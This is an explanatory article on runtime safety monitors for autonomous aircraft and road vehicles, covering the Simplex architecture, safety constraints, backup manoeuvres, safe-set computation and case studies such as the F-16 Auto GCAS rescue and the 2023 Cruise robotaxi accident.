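# Runtime Safety Monitors for Autonomous Aircraft and Vehicles: How Short-Horizon Safety Checks Are Designed, Verified and Certified

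## What a runtime safety monitor is

A runtime safety monitor is a small, trusted program that runs alongside a less trusted controller, which may be complex software or a human pilot. It checks at short, regular intervals whether the vehicle could still escape danger from its current state. When the last chance to escape is near, a simple manoeuvre prepared in advance replaces the controller's command. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance and have applied it to aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots.

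A rescue in May 2016 shows how little time such a system may have. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, in full afterburner according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point of recovery*, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from his own jet, radioed three times for him to recover, and a spoken warning sounded in the cockpit just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet, but the student remained unconscious. At about the moment of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft came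 out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The aircraft fell 9,000 feet in ten seconds, an average of 900 feet a second. At that rate, it would have fallen the last 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. Auto GCAS acts when the projected path of its own recovery manoeuvre would meet the terrain with a buffer added, regardless of the pilot's condition.

### One cycle through the parts

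Each cycle begins with a check of the monitor's and the backup's inputs, such as position, speed and a terrain map. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, calls this check input assurance. It must ensure that the data is trustworthy and that the monitor and the backup each receive the right data. Meanwhile, the primary function (the pilot or the complex software) produces a command from its own inputs, which do not have to be assured.

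The monitor then tests that command. In one standard algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor computes where the vehicle would be one time step later if it followed the command, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point. The simulated path must satisfy the safety constraint throughout and end in a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still or circling in clear air. If the path meets both conditions, the switch passes the primary function's command to the actuators. If not, the switch sends the backup command, and the next cycle starts from fresh readings.

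Suppose a car is heading for a wall, its backup manoeuvre is full braking, and the driver presses the accelerator. In each cycle, the monitor computes the position and speed the car would reach a tenth of a second later, and the distance it would then need to stop. If the car could still stop short of the wall, the driver keeps control. Otherwise, the car brakes immediately. Braking still works at that point because the monitor allowed the previous command only after checking that the car could stop from the resulting position and speed. The monitor doesn't need to predict what the driver will do, only how the car will move under braking, which is much easier to model. The guarantee would fail, though, if the road were wet and the model didn't account for it.

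Different groups of engineers use different terms. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the terms used in an aviation standard of the same name, which several of them helped draft for the standards body ASTM. Those terms correspond to the others as follows.

| Part | Hobbs and colleagues | Brat and Pai | Nagarajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | failure monitor | input assurance | input manager |
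| Primary function | primary controller | complex function | complex function |
| Monitor | boundary or safety monitor | runtime safety monitor | safety monitor |
| Switch | decision logic | decision logic | RTA switch |
| Backup manoeuvre | backup controller | alternative or backup function | recovery function |

A monitor may check only the behavior of the whole vehicle, or it may also inspect the primary function's output. In the second design, a trusted component receives an untrusted signal directly. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the standard's drafters were still debating whether the input manager should check that signal first. In either design, bad data from the primary function must not be able to corrupt the monitor.

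### Why test flights are not enough

Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues put at a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm this by flying, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours.

Even then the result would be weak. In the usual reliability model, given in the University of Illinois slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the chance of running for a time t without failure is R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. A system that averages one failure per billion hours has a 37% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, so a failure-free record of that length does little to show that the true rate is lower. That chance falls to 5% after about three billion hours. If the software changes, the earlier hours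 may no longer be relevant.

Certification therefore relies on evidence about how developers specified, wrote and checked the software. For complex functions, this evidence is often missing too. Nagarajan and colleagues give several reasons: the mathematics may be too involved, the software may be nondeterministic, the guarantee may cost too much, and makers of off-the-shelf components may have no development records that meet aviation standards. Learned software is even harder to verify. Researchers have had some success with neural network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex and changeable for a rigorous guarantee.

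Runtime assurance shifts part of the burden of proving safety from the primary function to a few other components. In the car example, the safety argument depended on the monitor, the switch, the brakes and the model of the car, not on how the driver chose the command. Engineers can therefore concentrate their proofs on those components, which are usually simpler than the primary function because they have no performance goals to meet. The proof gets no harder as the primary function grows. Engineers also don't have to repeat it when someone rewrites the primary function, as long as the vehicle and the monitor's inputs stay the same.

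Runtime assurance does not, however, remove the duty to assure the primary function it protects. Brat and Pai state this as a principle, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise want some prior confidence in the primary controller. For example, suppose the primary function makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 flight hours. To hold accidents to one in a billion hours, the monitor and backup may fail on at most one in 10,000 of those occasions, which a large test campaign could plausibly check. If the primary function errs every ten hours instead, the limit falls to one in 100 million, which is too low to check by testing. Both figures assume that the primary function and its protection fail independently, which would not hold if a faulty sensor fed both.

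### Monitoring, verification and assurance

Much of the literature uses "runtime monitoring", "runtime verification" and "runtime assurance" interchangeably. Brat and Pai separate them:

- Runtime monitoring is the observation of a running system, its functions or its environment.
- Runtime verification is monitoring in which the monitor's response comes from a verification procedure applied to its inputs as the system runs. Brat and Pai generally treat it as a synonym for monitoring.
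- Runtime assurance is monitoring together with one or more functions that it triggers, such as a recovery, a switch to a backup, an alarm or a shutdown.

"Verification" here means checking only the execution in progress, which is narrower than its usual meaning in software engineering, where a proof carried out before release aims to cover every execution the program could have. Runtime checks can therefore work on programs far too large to prove, but their results don't apply to later flights.

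Definitions of runtime assurance differ on whether a warning is enough. Under NASA's definition it is, so the voice that warned the F-16 pilot counted as runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues treat the ability to alter an unsafe command as the critical feature. Their stricter definition seems better for any vehicle that must survive when nobody responds to the alarm, as in May 2016, when the warning worked as designed but would not have saved the pilot.

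### Never and eventually

Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness properties of a running program. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two aircraft coming within 30 metres of each other. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as an aircraft reaching its destination. Leslie Lamport used both terms in a 1977 paper on proving programs correct, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later proved that every property of a program's executions is a combination of the two.

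"Never" and "eventually" requirements differ in whether a finite flight record can prove a violation. Once the aircraft have come within 30 metres of each other, the record up to that instant proves the breach, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. An aircraft that has not yet arrived may still do so, however long it has been in the air, so no finite record proves that it never will. A monitor has only the record so far and a few seconds of prediction, so it can enforce a "never" requirement but cannot detect a violation of an "eventually" requirement.

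Adding a deadline turns a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen, into a safety property. For example, "the aircraft lands within forty minutes" is a safety property because it is violated if the aircraft is still flying after forty minutes.

Detecting a violation is too late when the violation is a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour and only two feet away. The car still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but it is certain to violate it. A useful monitor therefore keeps the vehicle within a smaller set of states, called the safe set, from which it can still avoid a violation.

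A monitor restricted to safety properties does not ensure that the vehicle gets anywhere, which remains the job of the primary function. For example, a monitor that enforces only the distance to the wall allows a car to stay parked forever, because a parked car never hits the wall.

### From factory upgrades to an aviation standard

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. They originally built it to let people change software without stopping the machine. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where researchers had found a way to raise yield and quality with fairly small changes to the control logic. The line manager refused to install the changes because the last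 attempt to modify the code had stopped the process completely, and the technician who wrote it had left.

The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the program on several computers and use the majority result. Sha and colleagues pointed out that this blocks improvement. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex allowed the versions to differ as long as each kept the controlled machine within agreed limits, and a trusted safety controller took over if the new software did not. In a demonstration, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control program as it ran, adding any bugs they liked. By the team's account, the changes could improve the balancing but could not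 degrade it. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) still presented Simplex as a way to change control software safely while the system runs.

"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) moved the emphasis to reliability and questioned the common belief that building software in diverse versions makes it robust. "Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns" (Sha, 2008) illustrates the alternative with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, set a timer, and check afterwards that the list is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The list is always sorted correctly, and usually quickly.

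A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha proposed checking instead whether the state that follows would still lie within the region that the simple controller can stabilise. The system rejects a command that fails this test and accepts any other without proof that it is correct. He saw the same idea in the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older control laws of the 747. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, generalised the idea to a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

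Aviation adopted the idea over the following decade. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it "run time assurance" in 2013. Work in 2015 extended it to several layers of flight control, from stabilising the aircraft to planning a fleet's mission, and a 2016 study considered low-cost autopilots for light aircraft. ASTM published the first edition of F3269, for unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Hobbs and colleagues note that the revision allows for safety filters, which adjust a command instead of replacing it as Simplex does. The revision sets only high-level requirements for the monitor, the switch and the backup, and designers choose how to build them.

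## Choosing the safety constraint and the backup manoeuvre

Before building a monitor, engineers must decide what it must prevent and what the vehicle should do when that is about to happen. Both decisions come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle. Brat and Pai recommend deriving the monitor's specification from that analysis and from system-level requirements that domain experts have validated.

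### From a hazard to an inequality

The analysis begins with the losses that nobody will accept. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of life, injury, damage to the vehicle or other property, pollution, loss of control and failure of the mission. For two aircraft flying in formation, the obvious loss is a mid-air collision, and the hazard that leads to it is the wingman coming too close to the leader. In their example the two aircraft must never come within 30 metres of each other. With the leader at position (x_L, y_L) and the wingman at (x_W, y_W), the requirement becomes

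√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0.

The left side is the distance between the aircraft minus 30 metres. A value of 10 means there are 10 metres to spare, and a negative value means the wingman has broken the constraint. Engineers write every safety constraint in this form, φ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state, the list of numbers that describes the vehicles at one instant. Here the state has eight numbers, two for each aircraft's position and two for its velocity, but the constraint uses only the four position numbers. The monitor uses the velocities later to work out whether the wingman could still turn away in time.

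A vehicle may have to satisfy several constraints at once. For example, Hobbs and colleagues require a spacecraft approaching another to stay outside a minimum distance and not run out of fuel.

The inequality works as intended only under certain conditions, which its designers need to write down beside it. The formation example assumes that both aircraft fly at the same altitude. If the wingman passed 100 metres directly above the leader, the formula would give a distance of zero and the monitor would report a violation. The formula also treats each aircraft as a point, so two aircraft with ten-metre wingspans flying side by side at the limit have only 20 metres between their wingtips. The leader also moves, so the wingman can guarantee the 30 metres only if the leader never turns towards it more sharply than the wingman can turn away.

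Brat and Pai want developers to verify that the operating conditions they assumed match those of actual use, once for the monitor and once for the backup. One check can pass while the other fails. On a wet road, for example, a car's monitor may still measure the distance to an obstacle correctly while the braking distance assumed for the backup is much too short.

Brat and Pai then ask developers to identify how the monitor itself could contribute to a hazard, and to update the vehicle's safety analysis with the results. For example, a wingman that breaks away sharply from its leader could fly into a third aircraft in the formation. Preventing such a collision may require a second constraint or a different backup manoeuvre.

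### What makes a constraint usable

Every variable in the constraint must be one the monitor can measure or reliably estimate. Using fewer variables gives engineers fewer inputs to assure. It also makes safe sets easier to calculate in advance, because the methods for doing so scale badly as the number of state variables grows. The constraint should also be one whose violation brings the vehicle closer to physical harm. Otherwise the monitor will override the primary function, with whatever risk that involves, without improving safety.

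The 30-metre rule meets these tests, but "drive courteously" does not. No instrument measures courtesy, people disagree about what it requires, and a discourteous car may be perfectly safe. "Complete the mission" also fails, because it is a liveness property, whose violation a monitor cannot detect. Designers can sometimes derive a usable constraint from such a goal. For example, the spacecraft's fuel limit protects the mission, and a gauge can measure the remaining fuel.

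Traffic law often mixes the two kinds of requirement. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes the California rule for drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, which requires "all due care", something no monitor could check, but also requires the driver to reduce speed or take other action as necessary. An engineer could turn part of that into an inequality: while a pedestrian is in the car's lane, the car may go no faster than it was going when the pedestrian stepped in. A driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco would have violated this constraint in October 2023, when it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds that a woman took to cross its lane, because its learned prediction model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Checking the constraint would have required her position and the car's speed, both of which the car was tracking, but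 no forecast of her movements.

### Where the backup manoeuvre must end

A backup manoeuvre must end in a state where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. These states form the terminal safe set. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers commonly construct this set from what they know about the vehicle, because a small safe region is much easier to find than a large one.

Cars and multirotor aircraft can stop, but a multirotor can hover only as long as its battery lasts, so a landing site is the better end state for it. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers use a loiter circle, which must be wide enough for the aircraft to fly and clear of terrain all the way around.

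A spacecraft approaching a target in a circular orbit has two backup options. It can hold still relative to the target, directly ahead of it or behind it on the same orbit. It can also coast around the target on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, provided it starts with the right relative velocity. If half the ellipse's width is b, the craft never comes closer to the target than b, so the path is safe if b is at least the required minimum distance. In the idealised model, neither option uses thrust, so both also satisfy the fuel constraint.

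Many of these sets are extremely thin. A spacecraft whose speed is slightly wrong, for example, leaves the closed ellipse and drifts. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise designers to show that a controller pulls the vehicle back towards the set, or to find a larger safe region around the set.

Whether stopping a car is safe depends on where it stops. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls the end state of a fallback manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to a minimum.

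A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 affected 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also took down cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. One stopped car may be harmless, but a whole fleet stopping for the same reason is not. If the cars are waiting for help from remote staff, the event that stopped them may also have cut off that help. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, takes the episode as support for setting a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, a change to J3016 that he has sought for four years.

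The terminal safe set for a car therefore needs to specify location as well as speed. "Stationary, outside any intersection and clear of moving traffic" is a better definition than "stationary" alone. This state is also harder to reach, because the car must find such a place and drive there using whichever systems still work.

### One manoeuvre or several

A designer can give the monitor one backup manoeuvre or several to choose from. The F-16's ground-collision system has one, while Auto ACAS, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, chooses from nine. Experimental ground-avoidance designs for small drones and cargo aircraft have three or more, presumably because an aircraft that cannot climb over a ridge in time may still be able to turn away from it.

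A monitor that can choose from several backup manoeuvres can wait longer before intervening. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and its tyres can produce 6 metres per second squared of acceleration in any direction. Stopping takes v²/2a, or 75 metres. Moving two metres sideways takes √(2 × 2/6), or about 0.8 seconds, in which the car covers about 25 metres. A monitor that can only brake must therefore act 75 metres from the obstacle, whereas one that can also swerve could leave the driver in control for about another 50 metres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach in which the monitor keeps checking all the manoeuvres and engages the last one still available just before it is too late.

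However, the car can use those 50 metres safely only if the assumptions behind the swerve hold, because braking alone can no longer save it once it is closer than 75 metres. The neighbouring lane must be empty. The car will also still be travelling at nearly full speed after it passes the obstacle, so it needs enough clear road beyond to straighten out and stop. Each manoeuvre added to a menu brings more assumptions to verify and more computation in every cycle. It also requires a rule for choosing between manoeuvres, which could choose the wrong one.

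The choice of backup manoeuvre can depend on what has failed. In a filing to California regulators, Cruise (2024) described how its cars responded to increasingly severe faults. If a car's performance was degraded but it could still drive, it pulled over at the side of the road. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it lost all of that system, it stopped quickly in its lane. Stopping in the lane leaves the car in the worst place of the three but relies least on the remaining equipment.

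Simple, fixed manoeuvres are also easier for people on board to trust. Hobbs and colleagues report that operators trust a manoeuvre they understand and that fits their training, expectations and preferences. Pilots responded well to the F-16's recovery manoeuvre partly because they had been taught to fly it themselves. A trajectory optimised for each emergency might use less height, but a pilot who didn't recognise it could mistake it for a malfunction and resist it. Simple, fixed manoeuvres also suit older aircraft with little computing power, for which a designer may choose a climb, a descent or a turn at a set rate.

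### Conflicts, interlocks and doing no harm

Constraints can conflict even when the vehicle could satisfy each separately. Consider a car with an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind. If the car brakes hard, it avoids the obstacle but leaves the lorry no room to stop. If it brakes gently, the lorry can stop but the car hits the obstacle. A monitor that tested the two constraints separately would find a manoeuvre that satisfies each one and wrongly classify the car as safe. The monitor must test each candidate manoeuvre against all the constraints together, and act while at least one manoeuvre still passes.

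If none passes, the monitor needs an order of priority, which the designers should take from the hazard analysis. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that safety in practice often means weighing risks among primary and secondary constraints, although the mathematics treats it as yes or no.

Some conflicts depend on the vehicle's mode, so an inequality on its motion doesn't capture them. Engineers handle these with interlocks, which keep two incompatible conditions from occurring together. In a lift, one interlock keeps the doors shut while the car is moving, and another keeps the car still while the doors are open. A monitor may need similar logic. For example, an aircraft that is landing is supposed to approach the ground, so the F-16's system must not pull it up. However, the monitor doesn't protect the vehicle while the interlock holds. If a faulty signal indicated a landing during a real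 dive, the monitor wouldn't pull the aircraft up.

These rules follow from a general requirement that the monitor must not itself cause harm. Brat and Pai call a monitor "benign" if it does what its designers intended and nothing else, and does not interfere harmfully with the system it watches. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions. This ranking makes sense because a backup has authority over the vehicle, often when nobody has time to correct it, and a manoeuvre that is safe in almost every case can be disastrous in a rare one.

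### The Cruise accident

The woman entered the crosswalk against the signal, crossed in front of the Cruise car and paused in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

Cruise's filing contains two investigations that it commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent conducted a technical investigation. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version is heavily redacted, but its account of the car's behaviour after the impact is unfavourable to Cruise. Exponent gives this timeline, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

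| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 | The Cruise car, already braking, hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put it into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
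| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The second movement was a backup manoeuvre. A component called the Collision Detection Subsystem was meant to recognise an impact and choose the response. Unlike the monitors described so far, it reacted to collisions rather than predicting them, but it also chose from a set of prepared responses. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes two of them. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. The choice depended on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

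The software got the location of the impact wrong. It used the tracks of nearby objects from the instant before to work out where the impact had occurred. The woman was lying so low and so close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidars (laser sensors that measure distance), which detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

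The car was already in the outermost lane, so the manoeuvre should not have started. But the car's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the car's position and moved the car to find another.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The design wrongly assumed that after a side impact the car could move forward without harming the person it had hit. The kerb may have been a good place to stop, but pulling over is safe only if no one is under the car or caught on it, and nobody had ensured this at the start of the manoeuvre. Brat and Pai ask for verification that a backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor may invoke it. This backup was not safe when a pedestrian was under the car.

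Cruise's designers had allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but not about where the object was. The subsystem treated any object that was not a motor vehicle as a pedestrian, so its response did not change when the software lost track of what the car had hit. When the tracks were poor, the car could similarly have assumed the worst location, directly in front, and stayed still.

The car stopped the second time because her body resisted its motion, which made a wheel slip and triggered the degraded state. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout, but the software detected them only briefly, did not classify or track them, and did not stop the car because of them. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet without the wheel slip, according to the Quinn Emanuel report as cited by Koopman.

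Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified. In this case, staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. He suspects that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded Cruise cars had blocked streets, encouraged this design. Blocked streets are a legitimate concern, as the 2025 power cut showed, but the obstruction gets worse over time, whereas a car with someone beneath it does serious injury in the first few feet it moves. Waiting before moving limits both risks, provided the car has a plan for when the remote connection fails.

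Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed the subsystem so that, by its account, the car would have remained stationary. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the accident, so the expected number of such collisions was between about 0.05 and 0.5. Road experience alone would probably not have exposed the assumption, but a hazard analysis of the pullover could have, if the analysts had considered where a person might be after the car hit them.

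## Computing the safety margin over a short horizon

Once engineers have chosen a constraint and a backup manoeuvre, the monitor must check many times a second whether the manoeuvre would still succeed. The simplest case is a vehicle driving straight at a wall, which involves most of the difficulties of the general problem.

### From the constraint to the safe set

Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed towards it and b the deceleration that the brakes can sustain. The constraint is d ≥ 0. Under steady braking the vehicle takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). It can stop in time only if

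d ≥ v²/(2b).

The states that satisfy this inequality form the safe set. With b at 6 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 8.3 metres and a car at 20 m/s needs 33.3, four times as much, because the speed is squared.

Hobbs and colleagues use the term "inevitable collision states" for the states between the safe set and the wall, where the vehicle has not yet crashed but is certain to. At 20 m/s, these states cover the last 33 metres before the wall.

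The safety margin is d − v²/(2b). While the car brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, since its derivative is (v/b) × (−b) = −v. The margin therefore stays constant, and a car that starts braking inside the safe set stays inside it. Such a set is called forward invariant under the controller, which here is full braking. A gentler backup controller has a smaller safe set because the car needs more distance to stop, 66.7 metres at 3 m/s². No controller can stop the car in less distance than full braking does, so the safe set for full braking is the largest possible, known as the viability kernel.

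### Allowing for delay and error

The figure of 33.3 metres assumes that the brakes act at the instant of the check. Suppose instead that the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to take hold. After a successful check the primary function keeps control until the next one, so up to 0.3 seconds can pass between the last successful check and full braking. In the worst case the car accelerates throughout, say at 3 m/s². Starting from 20 m/s:

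- In 0.3 seconds the car covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 6.1 metres.
- Its speed rises to 20 + 3 × 0.3 = 20.9 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes 20.9²/12 = 36.4 metres.

The total is about 42.5 metres. For a delay τ and an acceleration a, the general condition is

d ≥ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula for road vehicles is built in the same way, with another car in place of the wall.

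A monitor using the naive formula would not act until the car was 33.3 metres from the wall. Braking would then begin with 27.2 metres left, but the car needs 36.4 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at √(20.9² − 12 × 27.2), or about 10.5 m/s. An error of nine metres in the threshold leaves the car with half its speed at impact because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of the stopping distance.

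Sensors add their own errors. If the measured distance may be wrong by 1 metre and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the monitor must assume the worse value of each. A true speed of 20.5 m/s raises the requirement to 44.45 metres, and the distance error adds another metre, for a total of about 45.5 metres. This result is valid only if the two error bounds hold, so they have to come from evidence about the sensors.

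### Why a few seconds of prediction can protect indefinitely

A formula gives the safety margin for a car braking in a straight line, but most vehicles and manoeuvres have no such formula, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre for a few seconds at a time. Although each simulation is short, one can prove by induction that the protection has no time limit.

As in the standard algorithm, each check covers one more step of the primary function and then the whole backup manoeuvre. The manoeuvre must satisfy the constraint and end in the terminal safe set.

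1. The vehicle starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre is safe, such as parked.
2. Suppose that a safe backup is available at the start of some cycle.
3. If the check succeeds, the primary function's command runs for one step. This brings the vehicle to the state from which the monitor has just simulated the backup, so a safe backup is available at the next cycle.
4. If the check fails, the backup runs for one step. The vehicle is now one step further along a path already known to be safe. The rest of that path still leads to the terminal safe set, and the vehicle can stay there, so a safe backup is again available.
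5. One of these two cases applies in every cycle, so the vehicle never runs out of safe backups and never violates the constraint.

Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) traces it to model predictive control, a technique in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again.

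The horizon must be long enough for the backup to reach the terminal safe set. For the car, this takes 0.3 seconds of delay and 3.5 seconds of braking. If a designer shortened the prediction to one second of braking and dropped the requirement that it end in the terminal safe set, a car at 20 m/s, 18 metres from the wall, would pass because every predicted point would satisfy the constraint. But it would cover 17 metres in that second and still be moving at 14 m/s with one metre left.

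### What the proof assumes

Each assumption in the proof can fail in practice. In the table below, the car is travelling at 20 m/s. In every row except the first, it has just passed a check at the minimum distance of 42.5 metres.

| Assumption | How it might fail | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A safe backup exists when the monitor starts | Someone switches the monitor on 30 m from the wall | Even instant braking ends in an impact at 6.3 m/s |
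| The vehicle moves as the model predicts | A wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | Impact at 12.1 m/s |
| The surroundings behave as the model predicts | A lorry pulls out and stops 10 m in front of the wall | Impact at 11.0 m/s |
| Every check finishes on time | One check runs 0.2 s late while the car accelerates | Impact at 8.7 m/s |
| The vehicle can remain safe in the terminal set | The car stops short of the wall, on a level crossing | A train may hit it |

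The first failure is the easiest to prevent. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) includes the condition in its theorem: if the filter accepts the primary function's first command, the system remains safe at every later step. A designer can handle late checks by starting the backup whenever a result doesn't arrive in time. The wet road is more dangerous because the monitor would report an adequate margin until the car was already braking, too late to choose another action.

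### Safe sets computed beforehand or on board

The stopping-distance inequality defines an explicit safe set. Engineers work it out beforehand, and the monitor only inserts the current distance and speed. An implicit safe set has no formula for its boundary, so the monitor tests one state at a time by simulating the backup from that state.

Explicit sets are quick to check but hard to find. One method is to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid covering every combination of values of the state variables. With 100 values per variable, the two-variable wall problem needs 10,000 grid points, while the eight-variable state of two aircraft in formation needs 10¹⁶. Another method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling while the controller runs. If this quantity starts below some level, it stays below it, so the region below that level is invariant.

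Regions found this way are often smaller than necessary. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, equivalent to a weight on a damped spring, the position x and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function gives the safe set 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v² ≤ 1, an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. If the weight is released at rest from x = 0.95, the left side is 1.08, so the explicit test rejects the state. In a simulation, the weight swings back towards the centre and its speed peaks at about 0.52, so an implicit test would accept the state.

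The implicit test needs only one short simulation per cycle, so it remains practical for complicated vehicles. When a new obstacle appears or the vehicle's mass changes, the monitor can update the simulation without recomputing a whole set. However, prediction errors grow with the horizon. If the brakes deliver 0.5 m/s² less deceleration than the model assumes, the predicted position is wrong by 0.25 metres after one second and 2.25 metres after three.

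Simulation also produces separate points, and the vehicle might violate the constraint between them. At 20 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, the points are up to two metres apart, so a simulated swerve could pass through a lamp post without any point landing on it. Hobbs and colleagues consider sampling good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest smaller steps or a tightened constraint where it isn't. In this example, the car is never more than one metre from the nearest simulated point, so requiring one metre of extra clearance at every point also covers the path between them.

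Most designs combine the two methods, because the terminal safe set is a small explicit set. Enlarging this set shortens the simulation. If the car's terminal set contains only stationary states, the monitor must simulate 3.5 seconds of braking from 20.9 m/s, but 2.7 seconds are enough if the set also contains speeds up to 5 m/s with at least 2.1 metres clear ahead. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes a design that starts from a small safe set and enlarges it with predictions under a backup controller. The backup controller is used only in the calculation, and a separate controller keeps the system within the enlarged set.

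### Covering disturbances with reachable sets

A simulation follows a single path from one assumed starting state. The car's true starting state may differ from this because of sensor error, and its brakes may work slightly better or worse than the model predicts. Engineers account for these possibilities with reachable sets. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the vehicle could be in at that time, from any starting state in a given range and under any disturbance within given bounds. If none of the sets along the path touches an obstacle, and the last one lies inside the terminal safe set, the induction proof holds for all these cases.

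Suppose the car's position is known to within 1 metre either way, its speed is between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s, and its brakes deliver between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². The range of possible positions is 2 metres long at first, 3.5 metres after one second of braking and 9.5 metres after three. The monitor must keep the front edge of that range short of the wall.

Programs can rarely calculate these sets exactly, so they calculate a simpler shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain them. If the box doesn't touch any obstacle, the vehicle won't either. But the box also contains states that the vehicle cannot reach, and if only those states touch an obstacle, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily.

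*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on one-tenth-scale racing cars, in simulation and on a real track. Twenty times a second, a program computed boxes enclosing the positions the car could reach over the next second if the primary function's latest command stayed the same. It also computed boxes for the other cars, based on constant speed and direction. If the car's boxes touched an obstacle, a track wall or another car's boxes, a slower controller designed to avoid obstacles took over. That controller kept control until the primary function's commands had passed 30 checks in a row, which took 1.5 seconds.

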